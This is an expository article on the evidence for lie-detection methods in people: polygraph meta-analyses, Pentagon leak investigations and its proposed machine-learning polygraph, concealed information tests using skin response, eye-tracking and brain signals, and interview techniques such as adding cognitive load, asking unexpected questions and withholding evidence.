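In 2019 the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the research published since the Council's report and concluded that the polygraph still had a weak scientific basis and an unknown error rate. They argued that laboratory experiments are a poor guide to real cases and that many authors had misrepresented the Council's findings as evidence of high accuracy. They also described how a test no better than guessing could appear highly accurate in a study that relies on confessions to establish who lied.

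Honts and colleagues published their meta-analysis two years later, partly in reply. They dismissed most of these arguments as unsupported speculation and tested whether accuracy depends on the setting and the stakes. They included every English-language study they could find that met broad criteria, even if earlier reviewers had rejected its methods. This gave them 138 independent sets of results with 11,053 decisions, and 59 of those sets appeared after the Council had finished collecting data.

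Their main measure is the correlation between the truth and the verdict:

r = correlation(T, V)

T is −1 for a guilty subject and +1 for an innocent one. V is −1 for a verdict of deceptive, 0 for inconclusive and +1 for truthful. An inconclusive result lowers r less than a mistake does. The average r was 0.69, which is about what a test would score if it judged 78 percent of people correctly and 12 percent wrongly, and was inconclusive for the other 10 percent.

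Honts and colleagues convert 0.69 into an AUROC of 0.91, which is higher than the Council's figures. Most of the difference comes from the field studies. They averaged 0.76, which the same conversion turns into an AUROC of about 0.95, while the laboratory experiments averaged 0.64, or about 0.88. The laboratory AUROC is fairly close to the Council's 0.85. It is hardest to know who was lying in the field studies, which produced the higher figure.

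The same problem affects their finding about stakes. Accuracy rose from 0.61 when nothing depended on the result to 0.65 when subjects could win something, and to 0.76 when the consequences were real. Within the experiments, the increase from no incentive to some incentive was not statistically significant. The results with real consequences came almost entirely from field studies, which differ from experiments in many other ways. The data give no sign that high stakes ruin the test outside the laboratory, but they can't separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of how researchers chose and classified the cases.

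Honts and colleagues also looked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour impressive results, and found none. Their method, which checks whether small studies have unusually large effects, would not detect a shared flaw that inflated accuracy in large and small field studies alike. Adding more studies can't resolve Iacono and Ben-Shakhar's objection about confessions unless some of those studies established the truth without relying on confessions.

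Both sides have a stake in the argument. Honts has studied the comparison question test since 1980, and Mark Handler works for Converus, which sells lie-detection technology. Ben-Shakhar has spent much of his career on the rival concealed information test. But their practical estimates differ less than the tone of the argument suggests. Honts and colleagues report that tests caught an average of 88 percent of guilty subjects and cleared an average of 84 percent of innocent ones, although they warn that the studies used different criteria. Taken at face value, these rates give a failed test a likelihood ratio of about 5.6, far better than the 1.2 of an unaided human judge. That helps a detective with two suspects, but as the example of 10,000 employees showed, it isn't nearly enough to find a handful of spies. Honts and colleagues also acknowledge that problems within the polygraph profession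 lower accuracy in the field.

### Admissions as a benefit

Grubin's main argument for the polygraph is that, whatever its verdicts, the test prompts people to disclose things they had kept from everyone else. More than 100 sex offenders under supervision were asked to join his first British pilot, and about a third agreed. Probation officers considered these volunteers model cases and expected to learn nothing from them. Nearly all the volunteers made significant new disclosures, and about a third of the disclosures concerned risks to others, such as grooming young children.

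A larger study then found roughly five times as many relevant new disclosures in probation areas that used the polygraph as in areas that didn't. Both studies relied on volunteers, so the government ran a trial of compulsory tests. After a favourable evaluation led by the University of Kent, compulsory testing of sex offenders began across the country in 2014.

Vrij accepts that the tests produce more disclosures but questions their value. He says polygraph testing has had no effect on reoffending, which is the outcome that matters most. An offender who fails may admit something minor to satisfy the examiner while hiding anything that would send him back to prison, and the examiner often can't check. The polygraph test also usually comes last, when any further interview might bring out something new. To find out how much the polygraph contributes, researchers would have to give some offenders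 an equally long and skilful interview at the same stage without it.

Even a large effect on disclosures would not show that the test detects lies. As with staff screening, the effect probably depends on people's belief in the test, so a fake machine might prompt just as many disclosures for as long as people believed in it. Grubin made a similar point by quoting Richard Nixon, who said he didn't know how accurate polygraphs were but knew that "they scare the hell out of people."

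Grubin also says that passing the test reassures supervisors that they aren't missing something obvious, while Vrij says this reassurance is false and dangerous. Suppose 40 percent of offenders are hiding something, and 70 percent of them fail the test, as do 30 percent of the others. Passing then lowers the probability that an offender is hiding something from 40 percent to 22 percent. That gives a supervisor some reason to feel reassured, but not enough to stop looking.

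Polygraph tests may well be inaccurate when used to monitor offenders, because there is no known incident to ask about. If the examiner asks whether the offender has done anything worrying in the past three months, the offender may not think of the right incident. If the examiner asks about one particular activity, the offender can truthfully deny it and still have done something else. Offenders who are tested repeatedly also learn which topics come up. Vrij complains that examiners quote accuracy figures from tests about specific crimes as if they applied to monitoring too. Grubin replies that standard procedures, training and close supervision address many of the criticisms, and that the polygraph should complement other interviews rather than replace them. He doesn't think British courts should accept the results as evidence.

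### The Pentagon's search for leakers

The US Defense Department has used polygraph tests to try to find out who is talking to journalists. In March 2025 Joe Kasper, then chief of staff to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, issued a memo allowing the tests in a leak investigation (Michigan Public, 2025). Officials tested senior officers, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They stopped after one of Hegseth's advisers complained to the White House that investigators had unfairly targeted him, according to Salon (2025), which cited the Washington Post. That October, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described a draft plan for random tests among more than 5,000 headquarters staff.

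The tests resumed on a larger scale in 2026. In August, investigators tested about 50 military officers and civilians on the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, according to a New York Times report summarized in TheWrap's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (2026). They asked whether the staff had given journalists unauthorized information, including about a munitions shortage during the war with Iran. US officials also told CBS News that some of the highest-ranking people in the armed forces had taken tests (*Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*). A Pentagon spokesman would not discuss the investigation but said the department takes all leaks of classified information extremely seriously.

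These tests fall between a criminal investigation and staff screening. The munitions leak is a specific event, but a question about unauthorized information in general could cover many conversations. An officer may not be sure which were authorized. The number of suspects matters too. Suppose one of the 50 was the source, and the test fails 80 percent of liars and 16 percent of honest people, as in the earlier screening example. About eight innocent people would fail, and anyone who failed would have only a 9 percent chance of being the source. If the source wasn't among the 50, about eight people would still fail.

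A similar search in 1982 led to a false accusation. Polygraph tests on a Pentagon board of about 30 members failed to identify a leaker, but officials came to suspect John Tillson, a director of manpower management. He was cleared only after the journalist who had received the leak assured the defense secretary that Tillson was not his source. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, Brian O'Neill (2026), who spent 27 years at the Central Intelligence Agency, warns against the certainty such tests can appear to offer.

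### Polygraph Next

*Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon agency that vets people for security clearances, has requested $30.3 million over five years for a programme called Polygraph Next. The money would pay for automated scoring with machine learning and sensors that work without touching the subject. Congress had not approved the request when Stanciuc wrote in late September.

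In 2023 the Pentagon picked two firms to develop prototypes of the technology, according to Stanciuc. One, Presage Technologies, says it can read a person's pulse and breathing with an ordinary camera. The other, Altec Research, has a device that tracks head movement, facial skin temperature and pore activity. The Pentagon has also studied EyeDetect, a Converus product that scores eye movements and pupil size as people answer questions on a screen. By 2022 this research had reached live testing at the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Biometric Update's *Eye movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization*.

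In an emailed statement reported on October 5, 2026, in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026), the vetting agency said that active research for its "Modernizing Polygraph" effort did not use generative AI or large language models. It said the research also did not involve analysing voices, coding facial expressions or looking for micro-expressions, which are very brief facial movements. The agency said it would keep watching these technologies for possible later use. It did not address other AI models that, according to declassified slides, researchers had been developing to find signs of deception in speech and writing.

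The excluded techniques do not include the automated scoring or contactless sensing in the budget request. Automated scoring could reduce disagreements like those among the six interpreters, who applied very different thresholds to the same charts. But if an innocent officer who is terrified of losing his career produces the same chart as a guilty one, no software can tell them apart. Contactless sensors might make tests cheap enough to use on many more people, which would lower the share of leakers among those tested.

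## Tests for hidden knowledge, from skin response to brain activity

An innocent person can fail a comparison question test because the accusation itself frightens him. In 1959 David Lykken, the polygraph critic, published a test that avoids this problem. The examiner checks whether the suspect recognizes details that only someone involved in the crime would know, and never asks whether he did it. Researchers now call this the concealed information test, but in older papers they called it the guilty knowledge test. Aldert Vrij, who distrusts the comparison question test, called Lykken's test "brilliant" in the CREST debate.

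### How the test works

Suppose the thief who robbed Daniel's restaurant climbed in through a skylight, opened the safe with a drill and carried the money away in a rice sack. The police have kept these details secret, and Daniel says he doesn't know them. The examiner turns each detail into a question with several plausible answers. For example, he asks what the thief carried the money in, then reads out "a rucksack", "a pillowcase", "a rice sack", "a toolbox", "a bucket" and "a biscuit tin", pausing for 20 to 30 seconds after each while sensors record Daniel's reactions. People tend to react to whatever comes first, so the examiner may start with an extra item that doesn't count.

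If Daniel is the thief, the rice sack means something to him and should produce the strongest reaction. Psychologists call this an orienting response, the body's automatic reaction to something new or significant. Skin conductance rises, breathing becomes shallower and the heart slows. If Daniel is innocent, the rice sack means no more to him than the bucket. He may be terrified of the test, but his fear applies equally to all six answers.

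The examiner repeats this for the other details and counts how often the true detail produces the largest reaction. In Lykken's scoring system, the true detail on each question earns 2 points for the largest reaction, 1 point for the second largest, and 0 otherwise.

### Setting the false positive rate in advance

With six equally plausible answers, an innocent person has a 1/6 chance of reacting most strongly to the true one. The chance of doing so on two independent questions is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, or about 3 percent. The examiner can therefore choose the false positive rate before meeting the suspect, which is not possible with a comparison question test.

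Requiring a hit on every question would let many guilty people pass, so it is better to ask more questions and allow some misses. If each question has a probability p of a hit, the chance of at least m hits in n questions is

P(at least m hits) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where j runs from m to n and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions out of n. For an innocent person p is 1/6. The table assumes that p is 0.6 for someone who recognizes the details.

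| Questions | Hits needed to fail | Innocent people who fail | Knowledgeable people who fail | Likelihood ratio of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16.7% | 60% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.8% | 36% | 13 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.5% | 68% | 19 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.5% | 83% | 54 |

Adding questions reduces both kinds of error at once, which moving a threshold can't do.

The calculation is valid only if the answers are equally plausible. If the true answer is a rucksack, and most people would guess that a thief uses one, innocent people will score too many hits. Examiners can check for this by asking people who know nothing about the crime to guess. Milosavljević, Panjevac and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to Deceive*, tested 16 students this way before running a mock theft, and the students guessed no better than chance.

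The questions also have to be independent. If Daniel dropped a rice sack on his foot last week, a question about the drill will protect him, but repeating the same question won't. Repeating the bridge question didn't help Anna either. Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka (2019), in *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field*, cite an analysis in which 12 different questions asked once each were much better at separating people with hidden knowledge from those without it than one question asked 12 times.

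### Recognition is not guilt

A person doesn't have to lie to fail this test. *The role of response conflict in concealed information detection with reaction times* (klein Selle, Or and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants admitted recognizing half of the critical items and denied recognizing the others. Their skin response to familiar items did not depend on whether they denied recognizing them.

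An innocent person who witnessed a theft or read about it can fail a test for hidden knowledge. Milosavljević and colleagues gave one group of students a news article with pictures of the stolen envelope and other details of a mock theft. An eye-tracking test was up to 92 percent accurate at distinguishing these students from others who had not seen the details, although nobody in either group had stolen anything.

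Even a small leak weakens the evidence. Suppose that one innocent suspect in ten has learned the details and that these suspects fail as often as guilty ones. The overall false positive rate of the five-question test then rises from 3.5 to about 10 percent, and the likelihood ratio of a failure drops from 19 to about 7.

Examiners have tried asking about actions instead of facts, as in "Did you carry the money in a rice sack?", so that an informed but innocent person can truthfully say no. Ben-Shakhar (2012) reports in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* that this lowered the false positive rate among informed innocent people in one study, though half of them still failed, and made no difference in another. He concludes that examiners should not use the test once the critical details have leaked.

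A culprit can also pass because he never noticed a detail or has forgotten it. When researchers tested participants a week or two after a mock crime, the participants had forgotten some peripheral details, such as a picture on the wall, and no longer reacted to them. They still reacted to central details, such as the weapon.

### Accuracy in the laboratory and in police work

In Lykken's first experiment, the test detected 88 percent of the people who had committed a mock crime and flagged none of the innocent ones. Later results are weaker but still good. Matsuda and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of laboratory studies with average error rates of 4.1 percent for innocent people and 19.4 percent for guilty ones. At those rates, a failed test has a likelihood ratio of about 20, compared with about 5.6 for the comparison question test at the rates that Honts and colleagues reported.

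These experiments favour the test, because researchers make sure that guilty participants know every detail and that innocent ones know none. Real suspects also have much more to lose, but this may not weaken the test. Ben-Shakhar reports that laboratory participants who had a reason to avoid detection reacted more strongly to the critical items than those who had none.

Results from police cases are scarcer. Two studies of Israeli criminal cases found false positive rates of 2 and 5 percent, about as low as in the laboratory, but the tests missed 42 and 20 percent of guilty suspects. Ben-Shakhar thinks poor test design explains many of the misses. The examiners asked each suspect only about two questions, straight after a comparison question test, when the suspects' reactions had probably weakened through repetition. The first table supports him on the number of questions, since a test with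 two questions has little chance of catching a guilty person who doesn't react to one of them.

*The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* (Matsuda, Nittono and Allen, 2012) describes more detailed data from the Japanese police on 38 suspects who answered 113 questions. Later investigation confirmed that the suspects had recognized the critical item in every question. For each bodily measure, researchers tested statistically whether the reaction to that item differed from the reactions to the others. The table compares these results with AUROCs from a meta-analysis of laboratory studies.

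| Measure | Typical change on recognition | Laboratory AUROC | Recognized items detected in Japanese cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Rises | 0.85 | 52.5% |
| Heart rate | Slows | 0.74 | 49.5% |
| Breathing | Becomes shallower | 0.77 | 38.1% |
| Pulse volume in the finger | Falls | not given | 26.2% |

Skin response alone missed nearly half of the recognized items. But these results are for single questions, and examiners in real cases use several questions and all four measures. The researchers counted a difference as recognition if chance would produce one that large no more than 10 percent of the time. If the false positive rate was 10 percent per question, a test that required signs of recognition on at least three of five questions would flag about 55 percent of suspects who recognized the details and about 1 percent of those who didn't.

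That estimate is too optimistic because it treats misses on different questions as independent. About a quarter of people show little or no skin response to such items, so the test would miss them on question after question. Age may add to the problem. In *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity*, a 2026 study of people aged 62 to 80, nine of 28 participants had no measurable skin response in at least one condition, and breathing did not reveal concealed knowledge. Also, everyone in the Japanese data knew the details, so the data can't show how often innocent suspects fail.

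### Eye-tracking compared with the polygraph

A camera that follows a person's gaze can replace the sensors. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues (2026) gave 39 people both versions of the test. Twenty of them had first put on a cap and gloves, taken a key from a lecturer's jacket, entered his office and copied exam questions from his email. The other 19 knew nothing about the theft. Half of the participants took the polygraph test first, and the rest took the eye-tracking test first.

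In the polygraph test, participants saw one picture at a time and named it aloud. The test had four questions, each with one true answer and four false ones. An examiner who didn't know who was guilty scored the skin responses by Lykken's method, and a total of 5 or more out of 8 counted as recognition. In the eye-tracking test, participants looked freely at four pictures at once for 7.5 seconds, without answering aloud. They saw the pictures for each of seven questions three times. A machine-learning program then classified them using measures such as how long and how often they looked at the true detail.

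Eye-tracking classified 37 of the 39 people correctly, or 95 percent. It cleared every innocent participant and missed two guilty ones. The polygraph classified 30 of 34 people correctly, or 88 percent, and misjudged two guilty and two innocent participants. The examiner had set aside the other five charts after noticing deep breathing or hand movements. If those five count as failures, the polygraph's accuracy falls to 77 percent.

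The polygraph's two false positives among 17 innocent people are about what chance would produce under its scoring rule. With five answers per question, an innocent person has a 1/5 chance of scoring 2 points and a 1/5 chance of scoring 1. The chance of reaching the threshold of 5 points over four questions is therefore 63/625, or 10 percent. A threshold of 6 would have reduced this to about 4 percent but missed more guilty people.

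The experiment doesn't establish that eye tracking detects hidden knowledge better than skin response does. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, and the eye-tracking test had more questions, more repetitions and a different way of showing the pictures. The 95 percent figure also comes from the best of three types of program. The other two classified 64 and 74 percent of the same people correctly. Choosing the best program after seeing the results tends to exaggerate its accuracy, as with Ben's 100 worthless cues. In the similar experiment by Milosavljević and colleagues, guilty participants who tried to hide their recognition were hard to tell from uninformed ones.

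### Reaction times

A computer can run the test without sensors by timing how quickly people press a button. Suppose a man is hiding his identity. Names appear on the screen one after another, and he has to press "familiar" for a few names he has just learned and "unfamiliar" for all the others. When his own surname appears, he has to press "unfamiliar" even though he recognizes it at once. Overcoming the urge to press "familiar" slows his response.

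Klein Selle and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 23 studies in which response times to familiar and unfamiliar items differed by an average of 1.30 standard deviations. To find out why people respond more slowly to familiar items, they tested 292 people online. One group used the usual buttons, which required them to deny recognizing familiar items. The other group pressed "city" or "name", so they didn't have to deny anything. Familiar items slowed the first group by 36 milliseconds and the second by 23. Denial therefore explains part of the delay, but recognition seems to slow people down even without it.

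The delay varies widely from person to person. In the group with the usual buttons, its standard deviation was 34 milliseconds, nearly as large as the average delay. If the delays followed a bell curve, about one person in seven would show no delay. The test also depends on people pressing buttons quickly and accurately, which an unwilling suspect may refuse to do.

### Brain waves

Electrodes on the scalp can record a more direct sign of recognition. When a rare, meaningful item appears among meaningless ones, the brain produces a positive voltage peak, called the P300, roughly 300 to 800 milliseconds later. Because the peak comes so soon, the examiner can show items much faster than in a skin-response test.

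In *Decoding deception with the P300*, Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner combined 54 sets of results and found an average gap of 1.59 standard deviations. The gap was 1.95 when people were hiding personal facts, such as their own names, and 1.11 when they were hiding details of a mock crime. By the formula for two bell curves, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.92 and 0.78. The lower figure is more relevant to the police, and it is no better than the laboratory result for skin response. However, some of the mock-crime participants used countermeasures, which probably reduced it.

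Most mock-crime participants follow a script that draws their attention to the critical details. *Detecting Knowledge of Incidentally Acquired, Real-World Memories* (Meixner and Rosenfeld, 2014) instead used details from people's own daily activities. Its test perfectly separated 12 people who saw items related to their activities from 12 who saw only unrelated items. This is the best evidence that the method works on ordinary memories, but the sample was small. A test that detects only 78 percent of people who have the knowledge would still detect all 12 about once in 20 attempts.

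Knappe and colleagues found no field studies to include. Most participants were healthy young adults, but depression and substance use, which are common among criminal suspects, can alter the P300. In an earlier meta-analysis that Ben-Shakhar describes, 80 percent of the P300 studies came from a single laboratory, J. Peter Rosenfeld's.

### Brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which indicate where the brain is more active. Several studies found more activity in areas at the front of the brain when people lied or hid knowledge. But most compared group averages, which can differ even when many individuals don't fit the pattern.

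Ben-Shakhar found very few studies that used brain scans to classify individuals in a concealed information test. On average, the scans detected about 86 percent of people with hidden knowledge and cleared 92 percent of the others. These 2012 figures are close to those for combined bodily measures, which need far cheaper equipment. Many people also can't be scanned for medical reasons, so Knappe and colleagues consider scanning unsuitable for everyday police work.

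### Why Japan uses the test and most countries don't

About 100 Japanese examiners use the concealed information test in some 5,000 cases a year. The Japanese police no longer use the comparison question test. Their examiners work in forensic laboratories rather than on investigation teams, and they urge detectives to request a test before details of the crime spread.

Before each question, the examiner shows the suspect all the possible answers. If the suspect already knows the correct one, the examiner drops the question. If another answer bothers him, perhaps because he has just bought a watch and the list includes one, the examiner usually replaces that answer or drops the question. A typical test has four to seven questions, which the examiner repeats three to five times with the answers in a different order.

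Japanese examiners judge each question separately instead of adding up a total. A suspect who recognizes the time and place of a theft but not where the stolen item was kept, for example, may only have driven the getaway car. The examiners mostly judge the charts by eye, which appears to work fairly well. When 36 of them scored the charts of 152 laboratory participants without knowing who was guilty, they identified 86 percent of the guilty and cleared 95 percent of the innocent. These figures exclude the 20 percent of cases that they called inconclusive.

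Examiners also use a "searching" version when the police don't know the answer. If a woman is missing, the examiner can name several cities and see whether the suspect reacts distinctively to one. Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024), in *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, tried a variation on 81 people, some of whom knew the location of a planned mock attack. A dot moved across a map, and the informed participants' skin conductance rose and their breathing became shallower as it passed the location.

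A searching test gives innocent people less protection, because any answer can count as a hit. The chance that the same one of six cities produces the largest reaction in both of two rounds is 1/6, rather than the 1/36 for a city chosen in advance. The suspect may also react to a city because he grew up there. But if the police only use the result to decide where to search first, a mistake may waste only some of their time.

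The test is rarely used in the United States, and the usual explanation is a shortage of secret details. Podlesny (2003), in *Paucity of Operable Case Facts Restricts Applicability of the Guilty Knowledge Technique*, estimated that only 13.1 percent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's polygraph cases were suitable for it, assuming that a test needs at least four questions.

Ben-Shakhar doubts that this is the main reason, because the Japanese police often manage to use the test. He puts more weight on habit and training, since only five of 20 certified American polygraph schools formally taught the test. Even Krapohl, McCloughan and Senter (2006), in *How to Use the Concealed Information Test*, a guide in the American Polygraph Association's journal, call it the most researched and validated method available to examiners, but note that tests of deception are more common. Comparison questions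 are easier to write and work for almost any accusation, and American examiners often use them to obtain confessions.

The two explanations are compatible. The number of secret details available depends partly on whether detectives protect them, and detectives have little reason to do so if nobody plans to use this test. Japanese examiners can also manage with fewer known facts because they judge questions one at a time and can search for missing facts.

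Some cases would remain unsuitable for hidden-knowledge tests even with better habits. If Daniel admits that he emptied the safe but says his manager told him to, he will recognize every detail whether or not his story is true. Staff screening usually involves no known crime to take details from. In the Pentagon's search for leakers, an officer whose job involved the munitions shortage would recognize the leaked facts even if he had never spoken to a journalist.

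## Detecting lies from interviews and written statements

An interviewer with no secret details to test for has to judge a suspect by what he says and how he says it. Many people think the suspect's manner is enough. An international team asked people in 75 countries how they could tell that someone was lying. Graham reports that 64 percent said liars avoid eye contact and 28 percent said liars are nervous.

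### Why watching a speaker helps so little

Bond and DePaulo found an average accuracy of 54 percent across 206 studies, in which people judged whether 6,651 messages were truths or lies. About half of the messages in a typical study were lies, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. According to Graham, accuracy hardly changed whether judges read, heard or watched the message, or whether the speaker had planned the lie. Police officers did no better than students. An earlier review of 2,972 judges found no correlation between their confidence and their accuracy.

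Low stakes don't seem to explain these results, because Bond and DePaulo's data also included lies that murderers told the police and lies that people told their romantic partners. Their evidence suggests that people who badly want to be believed look more deceptive whether or not they are lying, so higher stakes may not make liars any easier to pick out.

People could be bad at this because they look for the wrong cues, or because even the right cues are weak. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail*, separated the two explanations with a model that breaks a judge's accuracy into three parts. Leaving out anything that the measured cues miss, it is

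accuracy = R(lie) × G × R(judge)

Accuracy here is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. R(lie) measures how strongly the best combination of cues correlates with lying, and R(judge) measures how strongly the cues correlate with the judge's verdicts. G measures how well the judge's use of the cues matches their real value, where 1 is a perfect match.

Hartwig and Bond found that people's instincts about lying were better than their stated beliefs, because the cues that influenced their verdicts very closely matched the cues that accompany lies. People say they look for averted eyes, but eye contact correlated only weakly with their verdicts (−0.15). The amount of detail in a statement correlated more strongly (−0.37), and liars do give somewhat less detail.

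If R(lie) is 0.4, G is 0.95 and R(judge) is 0.6, accuracy is 0.23. Teaching the judge to match the cues perfectly would raise accuracy only to 0.24, but doubling R(lie) would raise it to 0.46. Hartwig and Bond therefore recommend making liars and honest people behave more differently, rather than teaching judges about the existing cues.

The existing cues may be even weaker than they seem. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) describes a simulation by the psychologist Timothy Luke, which found that if journals slightly favoured positive results, the published studies would look much as they do now even if no cue helped people spot a lie.

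### Adding mental load

Lying usually takes more mental effort than telling the truth, partly because liars have to hold back the truth and watch their own manner and the interviewer's reactions. If the interviewer makes the interview harder, liars should struggle more than truth-tellers because they have less attention to spare.

In *Increasing Cognitive Load to Facilitate Lie Detection*, Vrij, Mann and colleagues (2007) made interviews more mentally demanding by asking people to tell their stories backwards. Forty students played the board game Connect 4 with an accomplice of the researchers. One person interrupted them to wipe a blackboard, and another came in looking for a lost wallet. Forty other students took £10 from the wallet, read a summary of the game and pretended to have played it. A uniformed police officer who didn't know who was lying then interviewed everyone, and asked half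 of each group to tell their story backwards. The backwards stories contained many more signs of lying. When 55 police officers watched some of the recordings, they were better at telling liars from honest people in the backwards interviews.

The method assumes that the truth is easy to remember, but an honest witness may have to think harder about an ordinary day last year than a liar does about a simple invention. The liars in this experiment also had no memory of playing the game. If Anna describes a real trip to Whitby and changes only the date, she can tell it backwards as easily as an honest visitor could. Rehearsal helps liars too, because they can then recall an answer instead of inventing one, as Walczyk, Igou and colleagues (2013) point out in *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars*.

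Researchers disagree about how much such interviews improve accuracy. Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) pooled studies of interviews that added mental load, encouraged people to say more or asked unexpected questions. They reported 71 percent overall accuracy, compared with 56 percent for standard interviews, but 67 percent for lies and 67 percent for truths. Overall accuracy can't be higher than the accuracy for both lies and truths in a single set of judgments, so these averages must come from different sets of results.

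Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, reanalysed the same data, separating human judgments from statistical classification, and found a much smaller advantage. They also objected that unreliable data had inflated the result. Vrij, Blank and Fisher (2018), in *A re-analysis that supports our main results*, replied that the link between unreliable data and high accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). This is a weak defence, because only 14 of the studies compared the two kinds of interview directly, so a real link could easily miss significance.

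Mac Giolla and Luke (2020), in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?*, looked only at human judges, whose accuracy averaged 60 percent, or 55 percent after a correction for publication bias. Judges who knew which cues to look for were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the others. This suggests that advice about cues becomes useful once the interview has produced a noticeable difference between liars and truth-tellers. In one of the most striking results, experienced American police officers improved from barely above chance to about 90 percent after eight hours of training. Brennen and Magnussen note that much of the evidence for the method these officers learned comes from a single laboratory.

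They also see a general problem with training studies. A judge who reads many statements about the same staged event learns what counts as a long or detailed one, but a detective usually has a single statement and nothing to compare it with. Scoring only each judge's first verdict would remove this advantage and might well lower the 76 percent.

### Asking unexpected questions

Liars often prepare for the questions they expect. Suppose Anna says she had dinner with a friend in Whitby. If they invented the meal, they have probably agreed on the restaurant and what they ate, but not on who sat nearer the door. An interviewer can ask each of them that question separately. If they were there, both can answer from memory, but if they are lying, each has to make up an answer on the spot, and the two answers may not match.

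*Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* cites research in which liars gave less detailed, less plausible or less consistent answers to unexpected questions, though its title suggests that the technique does not always work as planned. The best results come from the narrower task of detecting false identities. *False Identity Detection Using Complex Sentences* describes experiments in which people answered questions on a computer about their own identity or a false one. Honest people answered every question quickly and accurately, while liars were much slower and made many more errors on the unexpected ones. A man who has memorized a false date of birth may have to work out the matching star sign, whereas most people know their own. A program that used these differences in speed and accuracy identified false identities with about 95 percent accuracy.

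The method works only when a liar tells a false story without having worked out all its implications. A suspect who says only "I didn't do it" may give the interviewer nothing to ask about.

### A sorting task that is slower for liars

A timed task called TARA can test a bare denial, because the tester supplies the statements. They appear one at a time on a screen, and the subject labels each true or false as quickly and accurately as possible. Some concern the accusation, such as "I took the wallet", and others are plainly true or false, such as "I am sitting at a keyboard".

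An honest person can follow one rule throughout and press "true" for whatever is true. A liar has to follow that rule for statements about the keyboard, reverse it for statements about the wallet, and keep switching between the two. If neither makes a mistake, the liar should take longer.

Slow readers also take longer, so the tester needs to know how fast the same person sorts statements unrelated to the accusation. Even then, the accusation itself might make an innocent person hesitate, as in a comparison question test. The delay could also vary as widely between people as it does in the reaction-time test for hidden knowledge.

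### Asking for details that can be checked

Someone who says she was alone in her kitchen at the time of a burglary gives the police little to check. If she says she was on the number 25 bus, they can look for a ticket, a camera recording or another passenger. An honest person can mention as many such details as she remembers. A liar knows that details make a story more convincing, but also that the police may check them.

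Brennen and Magnussen describe a meta-analysis of 28 comparisons in which honest people gave more checkable details than liars, by 0.49 standard deviations. Liars gave no more uncheckable details than honest people did, although the researchers who devised the approach had expected them to add such details to compensate. A difference of 0.49 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64, or about 60 percent accuracy with a threshold midway between the two groups. Most of the studies were small, and the approach's inventors co-wrote many of those with the largest effects.

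*Lie Detection* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2022) uses game theory to work out when a vague story indicates a lie. In their model, a suspect gives either a precise or a vague account, and a judge decides whether to pay for a check before reaching a verdict. A precise account is easier to check. A guilty suspect must make an effort to invent one, and faces an extra penalty if a check exposes it.

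A simplified version, in which a check never discredits a true account, shows how the incentives work. Suppose that acquittal is worth 1 to the suspect and conviction 0, and that the judge convicts anyone who is vague. A precise lie is then worth

1 − c − v × r × (1 + F)

where c is the effort of inventing the lie, v is the chance that the judge checks it, r is the chance that a check exposes it, and F is the extra penalty. Let c be 0.1, r be 0.5 and F be 1. If the judge never checks, a precise lie is worth 0.9, so every guilty suspect tells one. If the judge always checks, it is worth −0.1, and guilty suspects do better by staying vague.

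Neither extreme is stable. If no guilty suspect lied precisely, the judge would have no reason to check, and lying would become worthwhile again. Suppose the judge considers a check a tenth as bad as acquitting a guilty person. Since a check exposes half of the lies, it is worth doing only if more than 20 percent of the precise accounts are false. With 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects, the situation is stable when 25 of the guilty give precise accounts and 75 stay vague. The judge checks 90 percent of the precise accounts, so guilty suspects do equally well either way. A precise account therefore lowers the probability of guilt from 50 to 20 percent even before anyone checks it.

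If the extra penalty doubles, the judge checks 60 percent of the time instead of 90, and 25 guilty suspects still lie precisely. If a check exposes 80 percent of lies instead of half, that number falls to about 14. Ioannidis and colleagues prove the same pattern in their fuller model. They also find that precision carries information only if the threat of checking is strong enough. With an extra penalty of 0.5 in the example, a precise lie would be worth 0.15 even if the judge checked every account, so all of the guilty would tell one.

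In the model, vagueness looks like proof of guilt because an innocent suspect can always be precise. The same assumption made a car dealer's silence so damning. But someone who really was alone in her kitchen may have no detail the police can check, such as a bus number, and this may be one reason why the measured difference is only moderate.

### Holding back evidence

Suppose Anna says she was in Whitby on Saturday, but Ben has a photograph of her car parked in Leeds that day. If he shows it to her at the start, she can say she took the train, whether or not she went. If he first asks her to describe the whole weekend and then how she travelled, she has to answer without knowing about the photograph. If she is honest, she will say she took the train, but if she has invented the trip, she may well say she drove, which would conflict with the photograph.

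The likelihood ratio of a contradiction depends on when the interviewee sees the photograph. Suppose that 60 percent of liars and 10 percent of honest people contradict the photograph when they don't know about it. A contradiction then has a ratio of 6. If they see the photograph first, perhaps only 12 percent of liars will contradict it, and the ratio may fall close to 1.

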